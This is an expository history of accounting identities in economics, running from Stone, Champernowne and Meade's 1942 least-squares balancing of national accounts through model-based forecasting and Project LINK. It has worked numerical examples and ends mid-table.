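# Accounting identities and adding-up constraints in economic forecasting since 1942

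## Why economic series must add up, and why estimates and forecasts do not

Many economic figures must add up exactly. Consumer spending equals spending on food, housing, transport and everything else that households buy. A year's exports equal the exports of its four quarters, and a country's employment equals the employment of its regions. Economists call such an equation, which holds by definition, an accounting identity. Estimates and forecasts of the same series usually do not add up, because people make them from separate sources or with separate models. In 1942 the British economists Richard Stone, David Champernowne and James Meade proposed adjusting all the numbers in a set of accounts according to how reliable each one was. Their paper dealt with estimates of the past, but forecasters later adopted the idea, and there has been debate ever since about whether numbers that add up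 are also more accurate.

The best-known identity concerns gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a period:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a carmaker builds 1,000 cars and sells 900. The equation still holds because national accountants count the 100 unsold cars as an addition to inventories (stocks of goods), which is part of investment. This rule keeps the two sides equal whatever happens in the car market.

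A behavioural equation, unlike an accounting identity, describes what people do, such as "households spend 80 pence of each extra pound of income". It may be false, or true in one decade and false in the next. Stone worked on both kinds of equation. Before the war, he and his first wife published one of the earliest empirical papers on the marginal propensity to consume, the fraction of extra income that households spend, according to Angus Deaton's dictionary entry *Stone, John Richard Nicholas (1913–1991)*.

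If the data do not fit a behavioural equation, the equation may be wrong, but if they do not fit an identity, and everyone has used the same definitions, at least one of the numbers must be wrong. This certainty makes identities useful, but they do not show what causes what. For example, imports enter the GDP equation with a minus sign, yet a household that buys an imported television does not change GDP, because the purchase raises consumption and imports by the same amount.

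### Three measures of GDP and three kinds of sum

Statisticians can measure GDP as production, spending or income. Take an economy with one farmer and one baker. The farmer sells wheat to the baker for 30, and the baker sells bread to households for 100. Output is 130, but 30 of it is wheat that the baker used up, so production net of such inputs is 100. Household spending is also 100. Income is 100 too, because the farmer receives 30 and the baker and the baker's staff receive the remaining 70.

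Real accounts have more lines, which are listed by the Office for Statistics Regulation, the body that oversees British official statistics. The production side is output less intermediate consumption (the wheat), plus taxes less subsidies on products. The income side is the sum of employees' pay, the operating surplus of businesses, the mixed income of the self-employed, and taxes less subsidies on production. The expenditure side is final consumption plus capital formation plus exports less imports.

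Compilers have to check more than the equality of the three measures. *Editing Procedures*, a chapter of the International Monetary Fund's manual on quarterly accounts, lists other checks. Components must add up to their total. In the manual's simplified example, manufacturing equals food plus textiles plus clothing. Across accounts, the amount of each product supplied must equal the amount used, although the supply figures may come from producers and the use figures from buyers. The four quarters must also add up to the year. In seasonally adjusted data, they do so only if the compilers have benchmarked the quarters, that is, adjusted them to agree with the annual total.

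In a full set of accounts, the same figure can enter several of these sums. Clothing exports in the spring count towards total exports, the uses of clothing, and the year's clothing exports, so any change to that figure affects all three. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) deals with this every year in its supply and use tables, which cover 112 industries and 112 products. It finishes each year's tables about 18 to 24 months after that year (ONS, 2022).

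### An example with four accounts

A small example with four accounts (production, income and outlay, accumulation, and the rest of the world) shows how a country's accounts fit together. Producers sell 210 of consumption goods and services, 47 of investment goods and 52 of exports, for a total of 309. They pay out 255 as incomes and 54 for imports, which also comes to 309.

Each of these entries appears again on the opposite side of another account. Consumers receive the 255 that producers pay out, and they spend 210, which producers receive. If no incomes or gifts cross the border, the remaining entries follow. Consumers save the other 45, which is 2 less than the 47 spent on investment. Foreigners, who sold the country 54 and bought 52 from it, lend it the missing 2.

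Stone liked to arrange accounts as a matrix, in which each account has a row for what comes in and a column for what goes out:

| Received by ↓ / paid by → | Production | Income and outlay | Accumulation | Rest of the world | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production | | 210 | 47 | 52 | 309 |
| Income and outlay | 255 | | | | 255 |
| Accumulation | | 45 | | 2 | 47 |
| Rest of the world | 54 | | | | 54 |
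| Total | 309 | 255 | 47 | 54 | |

Every row total equals the column total of the same account. Because each entry sits in one row and one column, the sum of all the row totals must equal the sum of all the column totals. So if three of the accounts balance, the fourth must too, and only three of the four checks are independent.

Even those three checks exist only if somebody measured the entries separately. According to Deaton, the whole system depends on this, because the accounts check one another only when compilers fill in each one independently. The saving of 45 and the loan of 2 above came from subtraction, which used two of the three checks. The remaining check is that sales and costs both equal 309.

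### Where the discrepancies come from

With real data, the 309 on one side might be 306 on the other. This difference, the amount by which a set of numbers fails an identity, is called a discrepancy. Most discrepancies have ordinary causes. The IMF manual describes customs offices that record goods when they cross the border or when an official processes the form, and governments that record payments when cash moves. Tax records may cover periods that do not match a calendar quarter. Firms reply late to surveys, and business registers miss some firms. A shipment that leaves the factory in March and clears customs in April causes errors in two quarters but none in the year, which is one reason quarterly accounts fit worse than annual ones.

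Estimates can fail to add up even when nobody has made a mistake. *GDP balancing in practice*, a study of nine national statistical systems, notes that some sources are accurate but incompatible because their owners designed them for different purposes.

The gaps are large enough to matter. In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) measures GDP from spending and calls the income measure gross domestic income. FRED's *Statistical discrepancy as a percentage of GDP*, a series on the St. Louis Federal Reserve's data site, put the gap between them at 0.0 percent of GDP in 2022, 1.2 percent in 2023, 1.0 percent in 2024 and 0.7 percent in 2025, as the figures stood in April 2026. Measured spending therefore grew over a percentage point faster than measured income in 2023, although the two are equal by definition. The year could look strong by one official measure and middling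 by the other.

Growth rates can also agree while levels do not. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent and real gross domestic income at 4.4 percent. These similar rates do not show how far apart the two totals were when the quarter began.

Forecasts fail to add up for a related reason. A forecaster might predict consumption from wages and retail sales, exports from demand abroad, and GDP from its own recent past. Even if each model is the best available for its series, the separate forecasts, which forecasters call base forecasts, need not sum to the forecast of the total. The balanced figures that the statistical office eventually publishes will add up, so if the forecasts do not, the forecaster knows in advance that at least one is wrong.

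Numbers that satisfy every such sum exactly are called coherent, but they can still be wrong. For example, a forecast of 60 and 40 for two regions and 100 for the country is coherent, but every number in it is wrong if the outcomes are 70, 50 and 120.

### Publish the gap, bury it, or share it out

A compiler who lacks the time or means to trace a discrepancy to an error can publish the discrepancy, as is the practice in the United States. Chen (2011), an economist at BEA, described the usual procedure as using the identities to reduce errors as far as possible and then recording what is left between the major aggregates. BEA now also publishes an equally weighted average of the two measures.

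Compilers can also close the gap by setting one item, called a residual, at whatever value makes the account balance. They usually choose inventories, because the data on them are poor. The IMF manual mentions that some countries adjust inventories to bring production and expenditure into line.

British practice mixes the two. For the latest two quarters, ONS uses the output measure as its guide to growth because it has the most data behind it, and adds "alignment adjustments" so that income and expenditure follow the same path. It publishes these adjustments and places them in company profits and inventories, which are the hardest components to measure accurately. ONS aims to keep them within about £3 billion a quarter, or 0.5 percent of quarterly GDP, but they exceeded that target during the pandemic. For the third quarter of 2020, ONS first recorded an income adjustment of £19.4 billion,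 more than six times the target. Its statisticians preferred to miss the target openly rather than force the components to fit. Once they had data for all four quarters of 2020, they recorded an income-side discrepancy of £18.3 billion for the year, the largest ever, and pointed to the difficulty of measuring the government's job-support schemes. By March 2022, new data had reduced the year's discrepancy to £6.4 billion and the third-quarter adjustment to £1.1 billion. Roughly two-thirds of the annual gap therefore came from early data that was later corrected, and users could see this because ONS had published the gap.

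Stone objected to residuals because an account with a residual always balances, whatever errors the other items contain, so the compiler can no longer use the balance as a check. In the four-account example, suppose true consumption is 210 but the survey finds 205. A compiler who derives saving by subtraction gets 255 − 205 = 50, when true saving is 45. An error of 2 percent in consumption has become an error of 11 percent in saving, and the account still balances. If someone had measured saving separately, even roughly, the account would not have balanced, and the compiler would have had a reason to recheck consumption.

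Stone (1984), in *Balancing the National Accounts*, took the residual errors and unidentified items in published accounts as evidence that the information behind them was incomplete, inconsistent and unreliable. He added that physical scientists had dealt with the same problem for over a century. When measurements failed to satisfy conditions that had to hold exactly, these scientists spread the discrepancy across all the measurements, adjusting the least reliable ones most.

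### Writing reliability down

To do that, a compiler has to express doubt as a number. Suppose a statistical office has three separate estimates of employment, in thousands: 100 for the country, 62 for the north and 35 for the south. Write them as a list, $\hat{y} = (100, 62, 35)$, where the hat marks an initial number. The identity is that the country minus the north minus the south equals zero. In matrix form this is

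$$Cy = r, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad r = 0.$$

Each row of $C$ holds one identity, and $r$ holds the values that the sums must equal. If four quarters must add up to a known annual total of 400, $C$ is a row of four ones and $r$ is 400. An identity imposed on a set of numbers in this way is an adding-up constraint. The initial numbers here miss their constraint by $C\hat{y} - r = 100 - 62 - 35 = 3$.

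An estimate is reliable if its error has a small variance. The variance is the average squared error over many imagined repetitions of the survey. Suppose the variances are 1 for the country, 4 for the north and 9 for the south, so that typical errors are about 1, 2 and 3 thousand jobs.

Errors can also move together. If a firm with sites in both regions reports all its workers at its northern head office, the northern figure is too high and the southern figure too low by the same amount. The covariance, which is the average product of two errors, is then negative. The covariance matrix $W$ collects all of this, with variances on its diagonal and covariances elsewhere:

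$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 & -3 \\ 0 & -3 & 9 \end{pmatrix}$$

The office can already use $W$ to judge whether a gap of 3 should cause alarm. If the covariance were zero, the variance of the discrepancy would be 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, for a typical gap of about 3.7. With a covariance of −3, the variance is 14 − 6 = 8, for a typical gap of about 2.8, because errors in the north and south partly offset each other. A gap of 3 is unremarkable in either case, but a gap of 15 would suggest a blunder, which the office should find before adjusting anything.

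Least squares is a way of choosing among the many coherent sets of numbers. Call the adjusted numbers $\tilde{y}$. Square each adjustment, divide it by the variance of the number adjusted, and add up the results; the best set has the lowest score. Leaving the covariance aside for simplicity, some candidates compare as follows:

| Treatment of the gap | Country | North | South | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
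| The country absorbs it | 97 | 62 | 35 | 9.00 |
| The north absorbs it | 100 | 65 | 35 | 2.25 |
| Equal shares | 99 | 63 | 36 | 1.36 |
| The south absorbs it | 100 | 62 | 38 | 1.00 |
| All move, the least reliable most | 99.8 | 62.9 | 36.9 | 0.64 |

Assigning the whole gap to the least reliable number works better than splitting it equally, so the habit of adjusting inventories is partly justified. Adjusting all three numbers according to their variances works better still. When covariances matter too, the score becomes $(\tilde{y} - \hat{y})'W^{-1}(\tilde{y} - \hat{y})$, and minimising it subject to $C\tilde{y} = r$ is generalized least squares.

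The hard part is filling in $W$. David Caplan writes in *Measuring GDP* that statisticians rarely know the size and nature of the errors in their sources for certain. For that reason, *GDP balancing in practice* rejects purely mechanical optimisation and recommends treating lasting discrepancies as evidence about data quality. This uncertainty is a good reason not to treat $W$ as known, but a weaker reason to use residuals, because a statistical office that lets inventories absorb the whole gap has also chosen a $W$, one that sets the variance of every other number to zero.

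## 1942: Stone, Champernowne and Meade adjust the accounts by least squares

Stone faced this difficulty during the war, when he had to assemble national accounts for Britain from sources that disagreed. He had started the war working on shipping statistics at the Ministry of Economic Warfare. Baranzini and Marangoni (2015) relate in *Richard Stone*, an annotated bibliography of his work, that Meade asked for him in 1940. Meade was studying war finance in the War Cabinet Offices and needed someone to work with him on the statistics.

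Fright (2020), in *The moments of, and movements for national accounts*, connects Britain's first official accounts with economists' fear of wartime inflation. The government was taking a growing share of the country's output, while households still earned wages they wanted to spend. Suppose households have 100 left after tax and saving, but the goods for sale are worth only 90 at current prices. Prices will rise unless the government collects another 10 in tax or persuades households to save it. If households actually have 103 left, the gap is 13, so underestimating what they have to spend by about 3 percent means underestimating the gap by almost a quarter.

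John Maynard Keynes had made a calculation of this kind in his 1940 pamphlet *How to Pay for the War*, using provisional figures. At his urging, the government published Meade and Stone's tables of estimated national income and spending for 1938 and 1940 with the 1941 Budget. The tables appeared in a White Paper (a government document for Parliament) on how Britain was financing the war.

Others had measured Britain's national income before Meade and Stone. Colin Clark, who taught statistics to economists at Cambridge when Stone was a student there, brought together estimates of income, output, spending and saving in a 1937 book. Deaton writes in *Stone, John Richard Nicholas (1913–1991)* that Meade and Stone added a system of interlocking accounts, like those in the four-account example. He credits Meade with the original vision.

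Meade and Stone (1941), in *The Construction of Tables of National Income, Expenditure, Savings and Investment*, set out the design in five tables. Table A held the basic material for a survey of national income, and the other four covered personal incomes and their uses, saving, foreign investment and home investment. The tables overlap. For example, total saving must equal the sum of home and foreign investment. Meade and Stone valued these overlaps as a "powerful statistical instrument for the cross-checking" of estimates.

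When they made the checks, the figures disagreed. In an interview that Baranzini and Marangoni quote, Stone recalled that anyone who tried to estimate the accounts could see at once that they would "never balance without adjustment". From the beginning, he had wanted a technique for balancing them.

### From an average to a whole account

In *The Precision of National Income Estimates*, Stone, Champernowne and Meade (1942) started from a simple case in which statisticians have measured national income, output and expenditure independently. If the statisticians cannot tell which measurement is most precise, they should take the plain average of the three. If they have good reason to trust one measurement more, they should give it a larger weight, and they then need a rule for choosing the weights.

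Suppose the three estimates are 100 for income, 106 for output and 103 for expenditure, with independent errors whose variances are 1, 4 and 4. The plain average is 103, and its variance is (1 + 4 + 4)/9 = 1, which is no better than the income estimate alone. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives weights of 1, ¼ and ¼, or ⅔, ⅙ and ⅙ when scaled to sum to one. The weighted average is 101.5, with a variance of 0.67.

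A weighted average is enough to reconcile three estimates of the same quantity. Most accounting identities, however, relate different quantities, such as consumption and investment, which must sum to a total. In their 1942 paper, Stone, Champernowne and Meade therefore applied least squares to the whole set of estimates and constraints, with the weighted average as a special case.

The White Paper covered 1938 and 1940, and Stone, Champernowne and Meade wanted to adjust measurements of what people had already earned, produced and spent. Stone wrote about forecasting a year later, but only to attack it, in a scathing review of Clark's *The Economics of 1960* titled *The Fortune Teller*.

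Stone, Champernowne and Meade reprinted Tables A, B and D from the 1941 article in an appendix. They demonstrated their method on a small artificial example, according to *Reliability and Quality Indicators for National Accounts Aggregates* (Wroe, Kenny and colleagues, 1999), a study that ONS prepared for the European Union's statistical office. Stone and his colleagues chose all the variances in the example by judgement and did not discuss in detail how a compiler should arrive at such figures.

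### The surveyors' version

The method was much older than national accounts. Stone cited the American engineer Mansfield Merriman, who published a bibliography of writings on least squares in 1877 and a textbook in 1884. Surveyors and physicists called the problem the adjustment of conditioned observations, which are measurements that must satisfy an exact condition. Wroe and colleagues trace essentially the same methods to the time of Carl Friedrich Gauss, in the early nineteenth century.

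The three angles of a triangular field must sum to 180 degrees. Suppose a surveyor's measurements sum to 9 seconds of arc more than that (a second is 1/3,600 of a degree). If the surveyor read each angle once with the same instrument, least squares subtracts 3 seconds from each. If one measurement is instead the average of four readings, its variance is a quarter of the others', so least squares subtracts only 1 second from it and 4 seconds from each of the other two.

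Surveyors can estimate these variances by repeating a reading and seeing how far the results scatter. An economist cannot do this for consumption in 1938. A second survey would show how the estimate changes with a different sample of households, but it might well miss the same shops and collect the same false answers. Economists could therefore adopt the surveyors' mathematics more easily than they could estimate the variances it required.

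### Deriving the adjustment

Write the initial numbers as the true values plus errors, $\hat{y} = y + e$. The derivation needs these assumptions:

- The errors average zero, so no number is biased.
- The compiler knows the covariance matrix $W$ of the errors.
- The true values satisfy the constraints exactly, $Cy = r$.

The adjusted numbers $\tilde{y}$ should be as close as possible to the initial ones, with distance measured by the generalized least squares score, and they should satisfy the constraints:

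$$\min_{\tilde{y}} \ \tfrac{1}{2}(\tilde{y} - \hat{y})'W^{-1}(\tilde{y} - \hat{y}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C\tilde{y} = r.$$

The ½ only tidies the algebra. To deal with the constraints, add one extra unknown for each of them, called a Lagrange multiplier, and collect these in a vector $\lambda$:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tilde{y} - \hat{y})'W^{-1}(\tilde{y} - \hat{y}) + \lambda'(C\tilde{y} - r).$$

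At the minimum, the derivative of $L$ with respect to $\tilde{y}$ is zero:

$$W^{-1}(\tilde{y} - \hat{y}) + C'\lambda = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \tilde{y} = \hat{y} - WC'\lambda.$$

Multiply this by $C$. The left side becomes $C\tilde{y}$, which must equal $r$, so

$$r = C\hat{y} - CWC'\lambda, \qquad \text{and} \qquad \lambda = (CWC')^{-1}(C\hat{y} - r).$$

Putting this value of $\lambda$ back into the expression for $\tilde{y}$ gives the adjustment formula:

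$$\tilde{y} = \hat{y} - WC'(CWC')^{-1}(C\hat{y} - r).$$

The last bracket, $C\hat{y} - r$, is the list of discrepancies. Because the true values satisfy the constraints, the discrepancies come only from errors, so $C\hat{y} - r = Ce$. The matrix $CWC'$ is the covariance matrix of the discrepancies, which shows how large they usually are. The matrix $WC'$ holds the covariance between each number's error and each discrepancy. The formula is therefore a regression in which the compiler predicts each error from the discrepancies and subtracts the prediction.

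The inverse of $CWC'$ exists only if no constraint follows from the others. In the four-account example of the previous section, the fourth account must balance if the other three do, so the compiler must leave out one of the four constraints. Because the final formula does not contain $W^{-1}$, the compiler can give a number that is known exactly a variance of zero, and the adjustment will not change it.

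If the errors follow a normal distribution, $\tilde{y}$ is the maximum likelihood estimate, the coherent set of values under which the initial numbers are most probable. Without that assumption, it still has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate that is linear in the initial numbers. Forecasters working on hierarchies derived an equivalent formula in the 2010s.

The errors that remain after the adjustment also have a covariance matrix. Write $M = WC'(CWC')^{-1}$, so that the adjusted numbers miss the truth by

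$$\tilde{y} - y = e - MCe = (I - MC)e,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The covariance matrix of these errors is

$$(I - MC)W(I - MC)' = W - MCW - WC'M' + MCWC'M'.$$

From the definition of $M$, $MCWC' = WC'$. The last two terms therefore cancel, which leaves

$$\text{Var}(\tilde{y} - y) = W - WC'(CWC')^{-1}CW.$$

The matrix after the minus sign cannot have a negative number on its diagonal, so under the assumptions, balancing never raises the variance of any estimate, and it lowers the variance of every estimate whose error is correlated with a discrepancy. This was the argument that making the estimates add up also makes them more accurate.

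### Consumption, investment and a gap of 5

Suppose a compiler estimates consumption at 70, investment at 20 and the total at 95. The standard errors, which are the square roots of the variances, are 1, 2 and 2, and the errors are independent. In the notation above,

$$\hat{y} = \begin{pmatrix} 70 \\ 20 \\ 95 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad r = 0, \quad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

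The discrepancy is 70 + 20 − 95 = −5. Its variance, $CWC'$, is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, for a typical gap of 3. A gap of 5 or more would arise about one time in ten if the errors were normal, so the compiler has no strong reason to suspect a blunder. The vector $WC'$ is (1, 4, −4), and the formula becomes

$$\tilde{y} = \begin{pmatrix} 70 \\ 20 \\ 95 \end{pmatrix} + \frac{5}{9}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 4 \\ -4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 70.56 \\ 22.22 \\ 92.78 \end{pmatrix}.$$

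Consumption takes one-ninth of the gap, and investment and the total take four-ninths each, in proportion to their variances:

| | Initial | Variance | Adjustment | Adjusted | Variance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 70 | 1 | +0.56 | 70.56 | 0.89 |
| Investment | 20 | 4 | +2.22 | 22.22 | 2.22 |
| Total | 95 | 4 | −2.22 | 92.78 | 2.22 |

The variances fall because the identity provides a second estimate of every number. The compiler measured the total directly as 95, with a variance of 4, but can also add consumption and investment to get 90, with a variance of 1 + 4 = 5. Weighting the 95 and the 90 by the inverse of their variances gives 92.78, with a variance of 2.22, as in the table. The second estimate of consumption is 95 − 20 = 75, with a variance of 8. This is much less precise than the direct estimate, which has a variance of 1, so consumption moves little and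 its variance falls by only 11 percent.

Doubling all three standard errors would not change the adjusted numbers, because only the relative sizes of the variances affect how the discrepancy is divided, but it would quadruple the variances of the adjusted numbers. A compiler who can say only that investment is twice as uncertain as consumption can therefore balance the accounts but cannot put margins of error on the result.

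Wroe and colleagues write that the variances do not change if the initial numbers already satisfy the constraints. This is right if the compiler obtained one number from the others by subtraction, since the agreement is then automatic, but wrong if the compiler measured each number separately. Three independent measurements that agree are better evidence than any one of them, and the variances fall to the same values whether the gap is 5 or zero because the covariance formula does not contain $\hat{y}$.

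### When the errors move together

Suppose the compiler uses the same survey of building firms to estimate investment and the total. If the survey misses a firm, both estimates are too low, and their errors offset each other in the discrepancy. Any remaining discrepancy is therefore more likely to come from consumption than it would be if the errors were uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors, their covariance is 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 2. The vector $WC'$ changes from (1, 4, −4) to (1, 2, −2), and the variance of the discrepancy falls from 9 to 5.

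Errors can also offset each other between consumption and investment. If the compiler counts some cars that firms bought as purchases by households, consumption is too high and investment too low. A correlation of −0.5 gives a covariance of −1. The results differ as follows:

| Correlated errors | Consumption | Investment | Total | Variances afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.56 | 22.22 | 92.78 | 0.89, 2.22, 2.22 |
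| Investment and total, 0.5 | 71.00 | 22.00 | 93.00 | 0.80, 3.20, 3.20 |
| Consumption and investment, −0.5 | 70.00 | 22.14 | 92.14 | 1.00, 2.71, 1.71 |

In the last row, consumption does not change, and its variance stays at 1. Its error is uncorrelated with the gap because when consumption is too high, investment tends to be too low by the same amount. With a correlation of −0.75, consumption would fall to 69.58, although the two components initially added up to less than the total.

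The adjustment depends heavily on the covariances. In the extreme case where the errors in investment and the total were always identical, they would cancel, and the gap could come only from consumption. The formula would then move consumption, the most reliable of the three, all the way to 75 and give it a variance of zero. But the typical gap in that case would be 1, and the compiler has found a gap of 5, so it is sensible to doubt the assumed correlation.

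### Consistent numbers that are still wrong

Stone began his 1984 account of the method with a caution from Merriman's textbook: "The absolutely true values of the observed quantities cannot in general be found". Merriman advised scientists to accept the most probable values they could derive from the measurements. The initial numbers and the assumptions about their errors limit how accurate an adjusted set of accounts can be.

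Some errors cause no discrepancy in the accounts. If households pay 5 in cash for repairs and neither the spending survey nor the output survey records it, consumption and the total are both 5 too low, and the account still balances. In general, a bias $b$ causes no discrepancy if $Cb = 0$, and no choice of weights can then remove it.

A bias that does cause a gap can lead the adjustment to make accurate figures worse. Suppose the true values are 70, 25 and 95, but investment is measured at 20 because the survey always misses small builders. The adjustment reduces the error in investment from 5 to 2.78, but it also moves consumption from 70 to 70.56 and the total from 95 to 92.78, although both were exactly right. The compiler would do better to include the missing builders in the survey.

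Wrong weights can make a figure less accurate even when there is no bias, because the guarantee that no variance will rise holds only if $W$ is right. Suppose the variances really are 1, 4 and 4, but the compiler believes that all three numbers are equally reliable and splits the gap equally, to get 71.67, 21.67 and 93.33. The error in adjusted consumption is then $(2e_1 - e_2 + e_3)/3$, where $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ are the initial errors in consumption, investment and the total. Its variance is (4 + 4 + 4)/9 = 1.33, up from 1 before the adjustment. The numbers now add up, but consumption, the most reliable of them, has become less accurate. The variances of the other two fall from 4 to 2.33.

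The constraint may also be slightly false. The angles of a large triangle on the earth's surface sum to more than 180 degrees, by about one second of arc for every 200 square kilometres. A surveyor who forgets this will adjust three good measurements to remove a real difference. A compiler makes the same mistake by comparing a total that includes sales taxes with components that exclude them. Both should correct $r$ or the definitions before adjusting the numbers.

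### Why the method lay almost unused

Few compilers took up the method, as Baranzini and Marangoni note, even though it was simple. Stone was in a good position to use it, because he took charge of the national accounts at the new Central Statistical Office at the end of 1941 and supplied figures for a White Paper at every Budget until 1945. But neither he nor anyone else had good evidence for $W$.

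Adjusting a set of 100 figures by least squares requires 100 error variances and 4,950 covariances. An experienced compiler might estimate that the figure for wages is good to within 2 percent and the figure for profits to within 10, but hardly anyone can say how the two errors move together. More than half a century after the 1942 paper, Wroe and colleagues still found that reliable information on such correlations was very rare. *A Monte Carlo Study of Alternative Approaches to Balancing the National Accounts*, a Bank of England paper, describes the reliabilities used in practice as usually subjective. A compiler who had to guess the weights could reasonably wonder whether the formula was any better than adjusting the doubtful figures by hand.

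The arithmetic was a second obstacle. The formula requires solving a system of simultaneous equations, one for each constraint, and ordinary elimination takes about $n^3/3$ multiplications for $n$ equations. Ten constraints need about 330 multiplications, which would take about an hour on a desk calculator at ten seconds each. A hundred constraints need about 330,000, which would take more than 900 hours, and the clerk would have to start again whenever a source revised its figures.

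Stone recalled that James Durbin, a statistician at the Department of Applied Economics in Cambridge, extended the method to several years at once and to systematic errors, which recur from year to year. This would have addressed part of the problem of bias, but Durbin did not publish the study. The method was so little known that Oleg Arkhipoff reinvented it and applied it to the accounts of Cameroon, in work he published in 1977. Stone apparently did not know of this. According to Wroe and colleagues, he believed that Ray Byron was the first to use the method in practice after 1942. Byron showed in 1978 how a computer could balance a large set of accounts.

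Official statisticians were slower still to adopt the method. At a conference in Stone's memory, Alberto Zuliani, the president of Italy's statistical institute, Istat, said that Istat had been the first official institute to apply it systematically (Giovannini 1995, *Social Statistics, National Accounts and Economic Analysis*). Istat did so some forty years after the 1942 paper. In a 1988 lecture at Istat, Stone said that more experience with the method was still needed, especially the kind that official statisticians could gain by adopting it.

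Istat's reliabilities were still judgements. Zuliani defended the method on the grounds that it forced accountants to state and justify those judgements, where they had previously reconciled figures by habit and discretion. Istat published its relative reliabilities with tables of the differences between the initial and balanced estimates, so users could check how far Istat had moved a figure and how reliable it had thought the figure was.

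## 1949 to 1984: forecasting models that add up by construction

Compilers who balance accounts start with numbers that disagree and must choose weights to reconcile them. Forecasters could avoid choosing weights by writing the identity into the model, so that every set of forecasts already added up. Builders of whole-economy models solved behavioural equations and identities together, while economists who studied household budgets chose spending equations whose forecasts summed to a given total. In both cases, the forecaster still decided, often without noticing, which numbers would absorb the errors.

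### Solving behavioural equations and identities together

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen built the first comprehensive model of a national economy, for the Netherlands, in 1936, and then built one for the League of Nations. Lawrence Klein and Arthur Goldberger published another early model in 1955 (Hendry, 2020, *A Short History of Macro-econometric Modelling*). Later builders kept Tinbergen's general design, which *Introduction and Summary* (Haitovsky, Treyz and Su, 1974) describes. Behavioural equations contain a random error and identities do not. The forecaster supplies some values from outside the model, such as tax rates, and solves for the rest. This requires as many equations as unknowns, so each identity takes the place of one behavioural equation.

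The smallest useful model has one equation of each kind. Let $c$ be consumption, $q$ GDP and $g$ all other spending, net of imports:

$$c = 20 + 0.6q, \qquad q = c + g.$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $q = (20 + g)/0.4$. If the forecaster expects $g$ to be 40, GDP is 150 and consumption is 110. Consumption and other spending sum to GDP for any value of $g$, including a wrong one. If other spending turns out to be 44, the model implies GDP of 160 and consumption of 116. The error of 4 in $g$ causes an error of 10 in GDP because households spend part of their extra income, and that spending becomes income for other people.

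The forecaster must also decide which variable will have no behavioural equation of its own. Suppose GDP, seen as income, consists of wages $w$ and profits $p$, and the forecaster writes an equation only for wages:

$$w = 0.6q + u, \qquad p = q - w = 0.4q - u.$$

Here $u$ is the error in the wage equation. Profits are the residual, so the whole of $u$ passes into profits with its sign reversed. If the model also had equations for rent, interest and farm incomes, profits would contain the errors from all four equations. If those errors were independent and each had a typical size of 2, the combined error would typically be 4, before counting any error in GDP. The model also has no profits equation in which a forecaster could use good separate information on profits, perhaps from company reports.

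In practice, forecasters added such information by hand. *An Analysis of the Forecasting Properties of U.S. Econometric Models* (Evans, Haitovsky and colleagues, 1972) describes how users of the Wharton and Commerce Department models changed the constants in individual equations to allow for strikes, data revisions or recent errors. If a preliminary forecast looked unreasonable, they might change the constants or the outside inputs and solve the model again. Evans had made his first forecasts in 1963 without such adjustments, an omission he and his colleagues later attributed to "a certain naivete".

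In the two-equation model, a forecaster who expects weak consumption might lower the constant from 20 to 18. Consumption and GDP then each fall by 5, so the components still add up to GDP. P. J. Verdoorn of the Dutch Central Planning Bureau, whom Haitovsky and colleagues quote, valued models because they let forecasters combine expert opinion from many sources and keep the result consistent. The model's coefficients determine how far each number moves, whereas the least-squares method of 1942 would adjust each number according to its reliability.

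Forecasters could also use the identities to see what an optimistic forecast required. In his Nobel lecture, *Some Economic Scenarios for the 1980's*, Klein (1980) reported projections from a version of the Wharton model with more than 1,000 equations. American growth had averaged just under 4 percent a year from the end of the war to the end of the 1960s. When the forecasters pushed the model back towards that rate, it produced higher inflation and large government and trade deficits. With growth of about 3 percent, the foreign balance stayed close to zero. Klein and his colleagues searched for a plausible path by trial and error, using conditions such as a stable savings ratio and a stable wage share. A model can satisfy all its identities without meeting any of these conditions.

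Johnson and Klein pointed out in *Stability in the International Economy* that the 1973 oil embargo left GDP unchanged in many models, because the fall in oil imports and the restraints on consumption offset each other in the spending identity. Almost every forecasting team, however, expected the shortage to reduce growth. Johnson and Klein produced that reduction by lowering inventory investment, on the grounds that inventory change is the difference between supply and demand. The identity held with or without their adjustment, so they could not use it to judge which forecast was better.

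### Project LINK: making world exports equal world imports

Every country's exports are other countries' imports, but a model of a single country cannot impose this identity. Klein explained that anyone forecasting one country has to assume figures for world trade and import prices. If every national team assumes 6 percent export growth while its import equation implies 4 percent import growth, the forecasts cannot all be right.

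Klein led Project LINK, an effort to join national models that began in 1968 under the US Social Science Research Council, according to the project's research centre. It started with seven national models, each built by a different team (Pérez García, 2005, *El Proyecto LINK de modelización económica internacional*). By the early 1980s, it had 32 national and regional models and about 6,000 variables (Hickman, 1983, *Global International Economic Models*). It had 80 models by 2005, and the United Nations now coordinates it.

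Hickman and Lau (1976), in *Pacific Basin National Econometric Models*, compare two ways of joining the national models. In "Mini-LINK", world trade was the sum of the imports that the national models predicted, and this total entered each country's export equation. The resulting exports did not have to add up to the same total. For example, imports might sum to 240 while the export equations gave 80, 97 and 72, which sum to 249.

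"Maxi-LINK" dropped the export equations. Each model still predicted how much its country would import, separately for food, raw materials, fuel and manufactures. A table of market shares then divided those imports among the supplying countries. Let $m_j$ be the imports of country $j$ and $a_{ij}$ the share that it buys from country $i$. The exports of country $i$ are

$$x_i = \sum_j a_{ij}m_j.$$

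The shares of all suppliers in one market sum to one, so adding up exports over all countries gives

$$\sum_i x_i = \sum_j m_j \sum_i a_{ij} = \sum_j m_j.$$

World exports therefore equal world imports. For example, suppose that countries A, B and C import 100, 80 and 60:

| Exporter | Sales to A | Sales to B | Sales to C | Total exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
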